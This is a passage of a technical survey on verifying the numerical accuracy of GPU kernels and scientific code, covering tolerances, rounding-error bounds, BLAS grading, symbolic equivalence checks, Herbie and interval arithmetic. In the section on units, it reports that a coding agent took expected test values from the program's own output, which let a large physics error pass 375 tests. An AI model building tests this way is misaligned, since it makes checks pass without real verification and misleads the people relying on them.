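PyTorch's default rtol is 1.6 × 10⁻² for bfloat16, 10⁻³ for half precision and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for single, with an atol of 10⁻⁵ for all three. Developers often override these defaults. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) found one kernel test with rtol and atol both set to 0.5 and another with an atol of 10,000. From the histories of eleven kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

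Tolerances can also be too strict, particularly when the reference is inaccurate. In one of Shi's examples, the exact value is about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, but PyTorch's bfloat16 calculation, which served as the reference, returned 0.0018158. The test rejected the kernel even though almost all of the difference came from the reference's error. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct kernels from one library, often for this reason. A requirement should therefore limit the error relative to the exact result, or to a reference computed in much higher precision.

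Special values need their own rule because no tolerance applies to a NaN. Shah and Shrestha argue that a few requirements with no tolerance would catch most of the faulty kernels that benchmarks now accept: infinities and NaNs must reach the output, repeated runs must agree, and the kernel must work for every array size. Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, propose that an infinity or NaN should reach the output unless there is a mathematical reason for it not to. For example, a matrix may be multiplied by a factor of zero that makes the routine skip it. They deliberately don't prescribe whether the output should be an infinity or a NaN. If x is more than half the largest number in the format, the sum of x, x, 3, −x and −x can be +∞, −∞, NaN, 0 or 3, depending on the order of the additions.

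### Three kinds of agreement

Developers usually check a kernel against a reference implementation, so they must decide what counts as agreement. They can require the results to match bit for bit, the two formulas to be equal over the real numbers, or the results to lie within a stated bound of each other. Each criterion rejects some kernels that another accepts.

| Reference | Candidate | Bit for bit | Equal over the reals | Within a relative 10⁻¹⁰ |
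|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 | 10¹⁶ + (1 + 1) | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| −2/(b + √(b² − 4)), b from 10 to 10⁸ | (−b + √(b² − 4))/2 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| −2/(b + √(b² − 4)), b from 10⁸ to 10¹⁵⁰ | −1/b | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Bit-for-bit agreement requires no tolerance, and it covers special values. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses this standard, and its checker rejected a kernel that differed from the reference only on the input −0. But bit-for-bit agreement makes the order of summation part of the requirement. GPU kernels are fast largely because they split a long sum among many threads and add the partial sums at the end, which changes the last digits. As Demmel and colleagues point out, IEEE 754 specifies single operations but not dot products, so two libraries can both be correct and still give different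 results. Bit-for-bit agreement also requires the kernel to reproduce the reference's rounding errors.

Equality over the real numbers permits any reordering of operations. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to prove kernels equivalent to PyTorch programs in exact arithmetic. The proof covers every input, so it catches a wrong sign or a missing term. It can't catch cancellation, because the textbook and rewritten quadratic formulas are equal for every real b. LARK's certificates include no bound on rounding error, which is instead tested on a GPU at a stated tolerance.

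Of the three, only agreement within a bound accepts −1/b for large b. This shortcut is sensible because it differs from the true root by about one part in b², which is at most 10⁻¹⁶ here, and it needs one operation instead of five. *TAO* (2025) applies this kind of agreement to neural networks running on different devices, with a calculated bound for each operation and a second threshold based on measured errors. The bound is hard to choose because it must be loose enough to accept every legitimate order of summation but tight enough to exclude mistakes.

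### The error bound for a dot product

The dot product of two vectors x and y of length n is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. Matrix multiplication consists of dot products and accounts for most of the computation in a neural network, so this bound is the natural place to start.

Under the standard model, each multiplication contributes a factor 1 + d and each addition a factor 1 + e, with |d| and |e| at most u. For n = 3, adding from left to right, the computed result is

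((x₁y₁(1 + d₁) + x₂y₂(1 + d₂))(1 + e₂) + x₃y₃(1 + d₃))(1 + e₃).

Multiplying this out gives x₁y₁ the three factors (1 + d₁)(1 + e₂)(1 + e₃) and x₃y₃ only two. In general, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever order the program adds in, so it has at most n such factors.

The largest possible value of n such factors is (1 + u)ⁿ. If nu < 1, then

(1 + u)ⁿ ≤ eⁿᵘ ≤ 1/(1 − nu),

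and subtracting 1 from the right-hand side gives nu/(1 − nu). In the other direction, (1 − u)ⁿ is at least 1 − nu, which is closer to 1. Each product therefore changes by a relative amount of at most γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), and adding up the changes gives

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), or γₙ |x|·|y| for short.

The bound requires nu < 1 and a calculation without overflow or underflow. The bound scales with the sizes of the terms, which may be far larger than the result. For example, adding 10¹⁶, 1, 1 and −10¹⁶ from left to right in double precision gives 0, although the exact sum is 2. This 100% error would fail a relative tolerance test, but it is within the bound of about 4u × 2 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 9. The result should be accepted if the requirement doesn't specify the order of summation.

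With a million terms in single precision, nu is 0.06 and γₙ is about 6%. In double precision it would be about 10⁻¹⁰. In bfloat16, where u = 2⁻⁸, nu reaches 1 at n = 256, and from there on the bound gives no information at all. (It already allows an error of 100% at n = 128.)

A running sum in bfloat16 can stop growing at 256. The format has no number between 256 and 258, so a program that adds ones rounds 257 back down to 256 every time. The usual remedy is to store the data in bfloat16 and keep the running sum in single precision. With 256 terms, the error bound for the sum is then about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

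The 6% bound can nearly be reached, too. In an example from Demmel and colleagues, the first product is 1 and every other product is u. Each addition of u to 1 is a tie, which rounds back to 1, so the computed result is 1 and the exact result is 1 + (n − 1)u. The error is 5.6% for a million terms in single precision. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, puts each product through only about 20 additions and lowers the bound to about 10⁻⁶. A requirement that specifies this order can be far stricter than one that permits any order.

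The error in most real sums is far below the worst case, because positive and negative rounding errors partly cancel. If one treats the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero, the total error grows like √n u instead of nu. For a million terms in single precision, the probabilistic bound of Higham and Mary that Shi uses is about 0.04%, and the probability that the error exceeds it is below one in ten thousand. Zhang and colleagues use the same √n growth to defend the tolerance of 10⁻³ in KernelBench-Verified. They estimate that legitimate errors can approach 6 × 10⁻⁴ after several long sums and nonlinear functions, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would reject good kernels. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also argues that the worst-case bound γₙ can greatly overestimate the error in low precision.

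But rounding errors are not random, and sometimes they all have the same sign. In Shi's example, a program multiplies 4,096 ones by a number rounded to bfloat16, then adds the products. The same small error occurs 4,096 times and adds up to 8, while a model that treats the errors as independent gives a bound of 1.42. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) found its probabilistic bound up to a hundred times tighter than the deterministic one, but for long vectors without negative entries, the actual error eventually exceeded it. Probabilistic bounds are therefore good for setting test tolerances but unsuitable for guaranteeing accuracy on every input.

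Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for each output from the input and a "precision plan", a list of where the program may round and to which format. The plan allows any order of summation. Shi tested the tool on 13 GPU operations and on 124 copies of them, each with one deliberate fault. Numoracle caught 116 of the faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four sets of fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one library with 53 faulty copies, fixed tolerances tuned to keep false alarms to 1% caught at most 31, while numoracle caught 50. The tool tracks shared errors like the one in the example above, but its default mode assumes that separate rounding errors average out to zero.

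### Grading matrix multiplication

The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) are standard vector and matrix routines. Chip makers sell or give away their own fast versions, many of them closed source. Many new versions also perform double-precision multiplication on hardware built for the short number formats of machine learning, and they lose different amounts of accuracy. Demmel and colleagues, including numerical analysts at Berkeley and an engineer at NVIDIA, propose to grade these versions. They no longer assume that trustworthy professionals write such libraries. They mention someone with one of the fastest entries in a QR competition who had read neither the problem's specification nor the entry's code, which a language model had written.

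Let C = AB be the exact product of two n × n matrices and E the error in the computed product. Each grade is a bound on E, where |A| is the matrix of absolute values of A's entries and f(n) is a factor that grows no faster than some power of n. The last column gives the permitted error in the top-left entry of one example product, with f(n) set to 1. In the example, A has the rows (1, 10⁻¹⁰) and (10⁶, 10⁶), B has the columns (10⁻¹⁰, 1) and (10⁶, 10⁶), and the exact top-left entry is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

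| Grade | Bound on the error in entry (i, j) | Permitted relative error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | f(n) u × entry (i, j) of \|A\|·\|B\| | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| B | f(n) u × largest entry in row i of \|A\| × largest entry in column j of \|B\| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | f(n) u × largest entry of \|A\| × largest entry of \|B\| | 6 × 10⁵ |

Grade A is the dot-product bound applied to every entry of the product, with f(n) = n. Ordinary multiplication meets it because it computes each entry as a dot product. Grade B suits methods that emulate double precision with short integers. Two of these, Ozaki I and Ozaki II, use one common scale for each row of A and each column of B, so small numbers lose digits when they share a scale with large ones. Grade C allows large entries anywhere in the matrices to make small entries of the product inaccurate.

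Strassen's method and its descendants can guarantee at best grade C accuracy unless they rescale the matrices first. In 1969, Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this recursively to blocks of larger matrices reduces the number of operations from about n³ to about n²·⁸¹. The method multiplies sums such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) and later subtracts the unwanted terms. If the first row of A is zero, so is the first row of the product AB, and grade A permits no error there because the corresponding entries of |A|·|B| are zero. Strassen's method gets these zeros by subtracting numbers computed from the other rows, and their rounding errors usually don't cancel. Demmel and colleagues cite a 1975 theorem that any method that always satisfies the grade A bound needs on the order of n³ operations.

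Whether grade C is good enough depends on the application. For one version of Cholesky factorisation, routines graded A or B provably preserve a strong error bound, which stays small even if the matrix is badly scaled. Grade C routines preserve only a weaker bound.

### Tests with a hidden structure

Someone without the source code has to infer the grade from the outputs. Demmel and colleagues developed tests for this by trying to cheat on them. The tests use matrices whose products are easy to determine but hard to get right with a method that takes less computation.

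The simplest test puts rows of zeros into A and columns of zeros into B. Strassen's method got 524 of 768 expected zeros wrong at n = 32, but a version that detects zero rows and columns got none wrong. The next test uses nonzero rows and columns whose dot product is still exactly zero, because wherever one has a nonzero entry the other has a zero. An audience member at a talk found a way to cheat on that too, by replacing every suspiciously small result with zero. The final version therefore plants some products that really are tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, next to huge entries that are multiplied only by zeros. Ordinary multiplication got all 16 planted values right. Both Ozaki methods got 8 wrong, and so did the version of Strassen's method with both cheats.

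A second series of tests fills the matrices with numbers from about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰ and shuffles them so that rescaling rows or columns doesn't help. Grade A allows an error factor of up to 32, and on one of these tests the factor was 3.3 for ordinary multiplication and 9 × 10¹⁵ for Ozaki I. A separate test distinguishes grade B from grade C by scaling whole rows of matrix A and columns of matrix B. Users can choose secret random seeds, and the authors suggest hiding several tests inside a single matrix to make them harder to recognise.

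Five production libraries earned an A in every test: Netlib BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Research versions of Ozaki I and II earned a B, and plain Strassen a C. cuBLAS earned its A with its emulation of double precision switched on. It checks how widely the inputs vary in magnitude and returns to ordinary double precision when emulation would be unsafe. Deliberately giving it a false range made its errors as large as those of Ozaki I. These grades cover square matrices of order 32 to 1,024, and a library may use another method for other shapes or on other hardware.

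The authors say in their conclusion, without qualification, that the tests cannot be gamed, but they admit elsewhere that they have no proof. They argue that a fast detector for the test matrices would also be triggered by many ordinary ones, so the program would lose the speed it was cheating to gain. This is plausible for a developer who wants a fast library, but it doesn't cover the authors' own example of a program that chooses its method at random.

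They nevertheless consider grading the practical approach for closed-source libraries, because the source code isn't available to analyse. Fountoulakis and colleagues put more weight on proved error bounds because, unlike a set of tests, a bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. However, their bounds assume the standard model, and they have yet to establish when a real kernel satisfies it. They also plan to test kernels. They would reject any kernel that exceeds its proved bound, but they wouldn't accept a kernel just because it stays within the bound, since worst-case bounds are often loose.

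The case for proof is stronger for AI-written code than for vendor libraries, because whoever asked an agent for a program normally has the source. The hardware may still be closed, however. Shi measured how the matrix units of two NVIDIA GPUs add up products, and both appeared to truncate instead of rounding to nearest, one after every 16 products and the other after every 8. An error bound for a dot product on either chip has to account for that chip's truncation, even if both run the same source code.

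## Checking symbolically that the code computes the intended formula

A bound on rounding error limits how much a program's output can differ from the exact value of the formula in the code, so it is of little use if that formula is wrong. A checker can look for a wrong formula separately by treating every number in the program as an exact real number and comparing the resulting formula with the intended one.

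### Turning code into a formula

The checker runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. Suppose the code for one root of x² + bx + 1 = 0 sets t = b·b − 4, s = √t and x = (s − b)/2. The checker records b² − 4 for t, √(b² − 4) for s and (√(b² − 4) − b)/2 for x. An if-statement splits the run into two paths, each with its own formula and the condition under which it applies. The checker unrolls a loop with a fixed number of passes into one long formula. If the loop runs until the values settle, the number of passes isn't known in advance, so the checker has to examine a single pass or rely on a stated invariant, an approach Turing suggested in 1949.

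Whoever builds the checker must decide how it interprets even constants. The 0.1 in a program could mean one tenth or the nearest double, which is slightly larger. A checker that uses the double will reject correct code whose intended formula contains 1/10.

A language model can avoid the translation by writing for a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates exact formulas. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models solve competition problems by writing scripts for SymPy, an open-source computer algebra system, with assertions to test the answer. GPT-5-nano solved 65% of 60 problems from a high school competition, compared with 52% for the best method that reasoned in prose. The score fell to 58.5% without the assertions and the repair of failed scripts, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical Python also replaced SymPy. Of the errors they classified, 56% came from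 setting up the wrong problem, which exact algebra did not prevent. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also warn that a script can pass its own assertions if they are weak.

### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

A computer algebra system usually checks whether two formulas are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. In SymPy's tutorial, subtracting x² + 2x + 1 from (x + 1)² gives 0 after simplification, while subtracting x² − 2x + 1 leaves 4x. This method always works for polynomials, because multiplying out and collecting powers gives each polynomial a unique form.

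The quadratic example also has a square root. Write s = √(b² − 4). The textbook form minus the rewritten form is

(−b + s)/2 + 2/(b + s) = ((s − b)(s + b) + 4)/(2(b + s)) = (s² − b² + 4)/(2(b + s)).

Multiplying by the conjugate, b + s, turns the difference into a fraction whose numerator contains s only as s². Replacing s² with b² − 4 makes the numerator zero, so the two forms are equal wherever the square root is real and b + s is not zero, which includes every b above 2.

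The second condition matters more when the equation is x² + bx + c = 0. The rewritten form is −2c/(b + √(b² − 4c)). At b = −3 and c = 0 it gives 0/0, while the textbook form correctly gives 3. A checker that only simplifies the difference between the two forms can miss this failure.

Without a second formula to compare with, the checker can substitute the result into the equation. For x = (−b + s)/2, the expression x² + bx + 1 simplifies to (s² − b²)/4 + 1. For every value of b, this is zero if the code uses b² − 4 and 2 if it uses b² + 4. The other root also gives zero, so the checker must also check that x lies between −1 and 0.

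An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied. A checker can use one to search for a counterexample, which here means real numbers with b > 2, s ≥ 0, s² = b² − 4, 2x = s − b, (b + s)y = −2 and x ≠ y. In these conditions, s is the square root of b² − 4, and x and y are the values of the two forms. No such numbers exist, and a solver that establishes this proves the two forms equal for every b above 2. If the code contains b² + 4 instead of b² − 4, the solver can return a value of b at which the results differ.

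An e-graph is a data structure that stores many versions of a formula and groups equal parts. The checker repeatedly applies stored equalities, such as (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y², and adds each new version without deleting the old ones, so it does not have to guess the right order of steps. If the code's formula and the intended formula end up in the same group, they are equal, and the equalities used along the way form a proof. *egg* (2020) introduced a software library that made this technique fast enough for general use.

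The stored equalities must be true. The rule √(x²) = x fails for negative x, and x/x = 1 fails at zero. *Better Together* (2023) therefore adds an analysis that tracks the range of each group's values, so a rule applies only where it is valid. On one of 289 test programs, these guarded rules succeeded where an older, unsound set had failed.

The quickest method is to evaluate both formulas at random points. At b = 3 the correct root is −0.38, while the code with b² + 4 gives 0.30, so one point is enough to reject the code. Agreement is weaker evidence, but for polynomials the risk of a false match is bounded. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/N, if each coordinate comes from a set of N values and the arithmetic is exact. With degree 20, a million values and three independent points, the chance of accepting two different polynomials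 as equal is at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

| Method | Proves formulas equal | Proves formulas different |
|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra | Always for polynomials, often for others | Always for polynomials, sometimes for others |
| SMT solver | Always for polynomial arithmetic with comparisons and roots, given enough time | In the same cases, usually with a counterexample |
| E-graph | If the stored equalities connect them | Never |
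| Random evaluation | Never with certainty | If a sampled point separates them |

Tarski proved that questions about real numbers are decidable if they involve only addition, multiplication and comparison. Square roots can be expressed in these terms, because s = √t means s ≥ 0 and s² = t. However, the worst-case running time of the usual decision method grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

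Elementary functions remove even this guarantee. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable, sine, the exponential and absolute value, whether it is identically zero. Much of the difficulty comes from sine. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sine can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution. Every checker must therefore sometimes give up, run forever or risk a wrong answer, though particular cases may still be easy. For example, a checker can confirm sin²x + cos²x = 1 with a single stored rule.

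*ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover formulas from data, compared the symbolic check with the random one. SymPy can fail to recognise a correct formula, so it gives a lower bound on the true success rate, while evaluation at 1,000 random points can accept a wrong formula and so gives an upper bound. The two checks agreed on the benchmark's data, and *ERBench* kept the random check because it was much faster.

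That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be a poor basis for a guarantee. Suppose two formulas in five variables differ by exp(−x₁² − … − x₅²), and the points come from −100 to 100 in each variable, as in *ERBench*. The difference exceeds 10⁻¹⁰ only in a small ball around zero, and 1,000 points all miss that ball more than 99.99% of the time, so the check would almost always accept the formulas as equal. Rounding can also make the check reject formulas that are equal. In double precision, it would reject the two equal forms of the smaller root at b = 10⁸, so it has to use more digits.

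Symbolic checks fail to recognise equal expressions often enough that people have built workarounds. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a SymPy-based check rejected −4in because the reference had the factors in a different order and an upright i. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends whatever SymPy rejects to three language models, which decide by majority vote. This probably makes the grading more accurate, but the grading is no longer sound, because two mistaken models are enough to accept a wrong formula.

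### Checking a discretisation with Taylor series

Simulation code rarely computes the intended formula exactly, because it replaces derivatives with finite differences. The checker then has to find out what the code approximates and how fast the error shrinks. Take the usual approximation to a second derivative,

(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h².

For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x ± h) = f ± hf′ + h²f″/2 ± h³f‴/6 + h⁴f⁗/24 ± …,

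where f and its derivatives on the right are taken at x. Adding the two expansions cancels the odd powers of h and leaves 2f + h²f″ + h⁴f⁗/12. Subtracting 2f and dividing by h² gives

f″ + h²f⁗/12 + ….

A computer algebra system can do this for any difference formula by treating f, f′, f″ and so on as separate symbols and reading off their coefficients. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a difference formula consistent if its error goes to zero as h does. The power of h in the error is the formula's order of accuracy. The table shows how typical mistakes appear.

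| Formula in the code | Expansion | Behaviour as h shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| (f(x+h) − 2f(x) + f(x−h))/h² | f″ + h²f⁗/12 + … | Correct, second order |
| (f(x+h) − 2f(x) + f(x−h))/(2h²) | f″/2 + h²f⁗/24 + … | Settles on half the right value |
| (f(x+h) − f(x) + f(x−h))/h² | f/h² + f″ + … | Grows without limit unless f = 0 |
| (f(x) − 2f(x+h) + f(x+2h))/h² | f″ + hf‴ + … | Correct, but only first order |
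| (2f(x) − 5f(x+h) + 4f(x+2h) − f(x+3h))/h² | f″ − 11h²f⁗/12 + … | Correct, second order |

The last two formulas are for the edge of a grid, where there is no point at x − h. A programmer who shifts the usual formula sideways gets the first-order version, a mistake that is easy to overlook because the result still converges. For f(x) = eˣ at x = 0, where the exact second derivative is 1, the central formula with h = 0.1 gives 1.0008 and the shifted one gives 1.106. Reducing h to 0.01 divides the first error by about 100 and the second by about 10. A test on a parabola would not reveal the difference, because both formulas are exact when f‴ is zero.

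The expansion requires a smooth function, so it does not apply at a shock wave or a kink. A consistent formula can also be part of an unstable scheme, in which small errors grow at every time step, so stability needs a separate proof.

The expansion also leaves out rounding. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026) explains that the rounding error in a second difference grows like 1/h². If f is about 1, errors of up to u in each of the three function values can add up to 4u/h². At h = 10⁻⁸, the Taylor error is below 10⁻¹⁶, but the rounding error in double precision can reach 4.4, more than four times the derivative in the eˣ example. The best h is near 3 × 10⁻⁴ and gives about eight correct digits.

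### Units and conserved quantities

Physical formulas must satisfy constraints that a program can check without the intended formula. For example, both sides of an equation must have the same units, and so must any two terms that the code adds. In *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a compiler works out the units of each expression from declarations in the code. It accepts F − ma, where both terms are in newtons, and rejects F − mv, where v is a velocity. The simulation code in *From Code to Figure* (2026) checks units with a C++ library, Boost.Units. Its developers switch the units off in the final build, so the check doesn't slow the simulation.

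A units check can't detect a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2. If x is a length in x² + bx + c = 0, then b is a length and c is an area, so the correct discriminant, b² − 4c, and the incorrect b² + 4c both pass the check. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), which checks units in language models' scientific reasoning, notes that its checks do not guarantee scientific correctness.

In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) describe about 12,000 lines of Rust that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote under their supervision. The program calculates how energy released in the early universe distorts the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They report five physics errors that every automated test missed. Symbolic checks would have caught some of these errors but not others.

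One error was an extra division by the electron density, which made a type of radiation come out about 10¹¹ times too weak. The 375 tests at the time missed it because the agent had taken the relevant expected values from the program's own output. A units check would have found it at once, since the coefficient should have been a pure number.

Checking units could not have caught another error. The code had (K/x³)(1 − n) for an absorption rate that should have been (K/x³)(1 − n(eˣ − 1)), where x is a scaled frequency and n is the number of photons per state, both without units. The error nearly halved one of the program's main results, from about 1.16 to 0.66. Substituting the equilibrium value n = 1/(eˣ − 1) reveals the error, because the correct rate becomes zero but the code's does not. In a third case, the code had −Λ(ρ − 1) instead of −Λρ in the equation for the electron temperature,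 which removed a cooling effect too small for the tests to detect. The physicists, who rarely read the code, found this error when they reviewed the equation in a draft of their paper. Symbolically subtracting the intended term from the code's term would have revealed it, because the difference is Λ instead of zero.

Conservation laws provide a further check. Suppose a program divides a pipe into three cells of width h and updates the amount per unit length in each with

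new uᵢ = uᵢ − (k/h)(Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁),

where k is the time step and Fᵢ the flow from cell i into the next. Adding the three updates cancels F₁ and F₂, so the total changes only through the flows at the ends, F₀ and F₃. A computer algebra system can confirm this for any formula for F, which also means that the check can't tell whether F is right. A program that sets every flow to zero conserves everything. Baker and colleagues had a subtler case: their code conserved the energy of absorbed photons but returned it as a simple change of temperature instead of heating the electrons first, so the predicted distortion had the wrong shape.

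### Searching for a more accurate form

Formulas that are symbolically equal over the real numbers can have different rounding errors, as the two forms of the smaller root do. A program can use symbolic equality to search for a more accurate formula among equal ones. Herbie does this, and *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions* (Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates its method with the quadratic formula.

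Herbie first picks 256 random inputs, spread over all magnitudes, and evaluates the formula on each one twice, once in double precision and once with many more digits. The error in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of floating-point numbers between the two results. The textbook form at b = 10⁸ has an error of about 50 bits out of 64.

To find the cause, Herbie gives each operation exact arguments and measures how much error that operation adds. For (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/(2a) with negative b, most of the error comes from the subtraction in the numerator. Herbie then tries rewriting the subtraction with its stored equalities (the 2015 version had 126). One of them, x − y = (x² − y²)/(x + y), is the conjugate step in general form. Herbie uses an e-graph to simplify the new numerator to 4ac. It also tries series expansions for very large and very small inputs, keeps every candidate that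 is best on at least one sampled input, and repeats the search. Finally, it combines the remaining candidates with if-statements, adding a branch only if the gain in accuracy justifies it.

For the quadratic formula, Herbie produces a program with three branches: the conjugate form for negative b, the original form for b from 0 to 10¹²⁷, and c/b − b/a above that. This program is far more accurate on average than the original, but with a = c = 1 and b = −10²⁰⁰ it overflows and returns 0 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Panchekha and colleagues state that Herbie gives no guarantee about the worst case and suggest analysing its output with a verification tool. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (2018) analysed Herbie's output with Daisy, which bounds rounding error for all inputs in a range.

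The original version of Herbie improved accuracy on all 28 of its textbook test problems, by up to 60 bits, and the code it produced typically ran 40% slower. The improvements Herbie can find depend on the equalities it stores as rules. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026), accuracy fell when the researchers removed the rules for trigonometric and exponential functions, and Herbie's handwritten rules still did better than automatically generated ones.

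Herbie's output may not even equal its input over the reals, because a series such as −1/b for the smaller root is only an approximation. According to Herbie's documentation, turning off series expansion makes the output more likely to be equivalent to the input but possibly less accurate. Another reason to check the output independently is that coding agents wrote most of the new code in Herbie 2.3.

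### Language models compared with Herbie

Language models can also rewrite formulas. Nguyen and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared four models with Herbie on 2,037 expressions. They built the expressions by substituting formulas from Herbie's benchmarks into one another, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each model had up to five independent attempts and up to five more with feedback on its earlier results. The researchers ran Herbie five times and counted its best result. They measured errors on at least 256 inputs per expression by comparing against results computed in 256-bit arithmetic.

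The four models had an overall success rate of 67.2%, against 93.7% for Herbie. The models' figure apparently counts every expression that at least one of them improved, because the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved only 45.5%. At least one model improved 79 (61.2%) of the 129 expressions on which Herbie failed. Two of the other models, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini, are small and date from 2024, and the study did not include the newer models that Hamdi and colleagues tested on finite element code.

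The models did well when a familiar identity solved the whole problem. One expression contained (1 − cos u)/u², where u was a complicated formula. For u = 10⁻⁸, cos u rounds to 1 and the result is 0 instead of 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2), which is exactly equal and avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers. The average error over all inputs fell from 4.5 bits to 2.6. Herbie kept the subtraction and approximated parts of u with short polynomials, which raised the error to 15.3 bits.

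Phi-4 failed on an expression that selects one of three cases by comparing x¹⁰ with two constants near 10²⁹. Its rewrite changed the constants to about 10⁸⁰ and replaced y³ with |y³|. At x = 1 and y = −0.5, the original gives √0.875, or about 0.94, and the rewrite gives √1.125, or about 1.06. Herbie added more cases and a combined multiply-and-add instruction, and improved the accuracy score by 21%. The models generally handled long constants poorly. On the 277 expressions that contained them, no model improved more than 22%, compared with 88.1% for Herbie.

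The models often changed the formula. The study reports that over 46% of the models' rewrites were not equivalent to the original, but this is the figure for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, 1,094 of its 2,037 results passed the equivalence check, so 46.3% did not. Phi-4's failure rate was 85.7%.

Some of these failures may be false alarms. The check rejects any rewrite that removes all the conditions from an expression, even though a single formula can sometimes replace several cases. It also treats a difference of more than 4 ulps as real and recomputes only small differences with extra digits. At b = 10⁸ the two forms of the smaller root differ by 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ulps, so a rewrite that removes severe cancellation could fail unless SymPy had already proved it equivalent. SymPy was given five seconds for each proof and succeeded for only 2.1% to 6.5% of the expressions, depending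 on the model. Nearly all the rewrites that passed did so by agreeing with the original at sampled points.

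## Running the code in interval arithmetic

The two forms of the smaller root are equal over the real numbers, but at b = 10⁸ only one of them gives a usable answer. A user who does not know the root can find out which one by running both in interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the program with two floating-point numbers, a guaranteed lower bound and a guaranteed upper bound on the exact value. If the input is a single number and the final bounds are far apart, the calculation may have lost digits.

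### Rounding outward

For intervals X = [x₁, x₂] and Y = [y₁, y₂], the basic operations are

X + Y = [▽(x₁ + y₁), △(x₂ + y₂)],

X − Y = [▽(x₁ − y₂), △(x₂ − y₁)],

X × Y = [▽ min(x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁, x₂y₂), △ max(x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁, x₂y₂)].

Here ▽ rounds down to a floating-point number and △ rounds up. Division uses the four quotients in the same way, provided Y does not contain zero. An increasing function such as the square root acts on each endpoint separately.

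If each operand's interval contains its exact value, the exact sum is at least x₁ + y₁ and at most x₂ + y₂. Rounding outward can only widen that range, so the computed interval contains the exact sum. The same argument works for the other operations, so applying it to each one in turn shows that the program's final interval contains the exact result. The ordinary floating-point result also lies in that interval if the program does the same operations in the same order, because rounding to nearest never goes past the adjacent floating-point number below or above. Both results lie in the interval, so its width bounds the rounding error of the floating-point run.

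At b = 10⁸ the interval for √(b² − 4) runs between two neighbouring doubles, 10⁸ − 2.98 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting b and halving gives the textbook form's wide enclosure, [−1.49 × 10⁻⁸, −7.45 × 10⁻⁹]. The rewritten form adds b instead, which gives an interval near 2 × 10⁸ whose endpoints are neighbouring doubles, 2.98 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Dividing −2 by this interval and rounding outward gives an enclosure of −1.00 × 10⁻⁸ that is two units in the last place wide.

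Overflow does not break the guarantee. At b = 10²⁰⁰, where the rewritten form returned −0, b² becomes an interval from the largest finite double to infinity. The final enclosure, [−2 × 10⁻²⁰⁰, 0], contains the true root, −10⁻²⁰⁰, and its width shows the user that no digit is certain.

The guarantee covers only the formula in the code, even if that formula is wrong, and it depends on how the machine rounds. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026), a statistics paper that proves part of its result with double-precision intervals, assumes that every basic operation and square root returns the nearest floating-point number, even when the result is tiny, instead of replacing it with zero. It also assumes that the computer keeps the stated order of operations and does not merge a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step. Compiler options that make numerical code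 faster often permit these changes.

Programmers can lose the guarantee too. In INTLAB, an interval toolbox for Matlab, converting the constant 2.3 to an interval produces an interval that does not contain 2.3, because Matlab rounds the constant to a double first. The user has to pass the constant as text. Similarly, if only u is an interval in 3·π·u, Matlab first multiplies 3 by π in ordinary arithmetic, and the resulting interval may not contain the exact value. A coding agent that converts a program by changing only the type of its inputs could easily make both mistakes, and the output would still look like an enclosure.

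### Why intervals grow too wide

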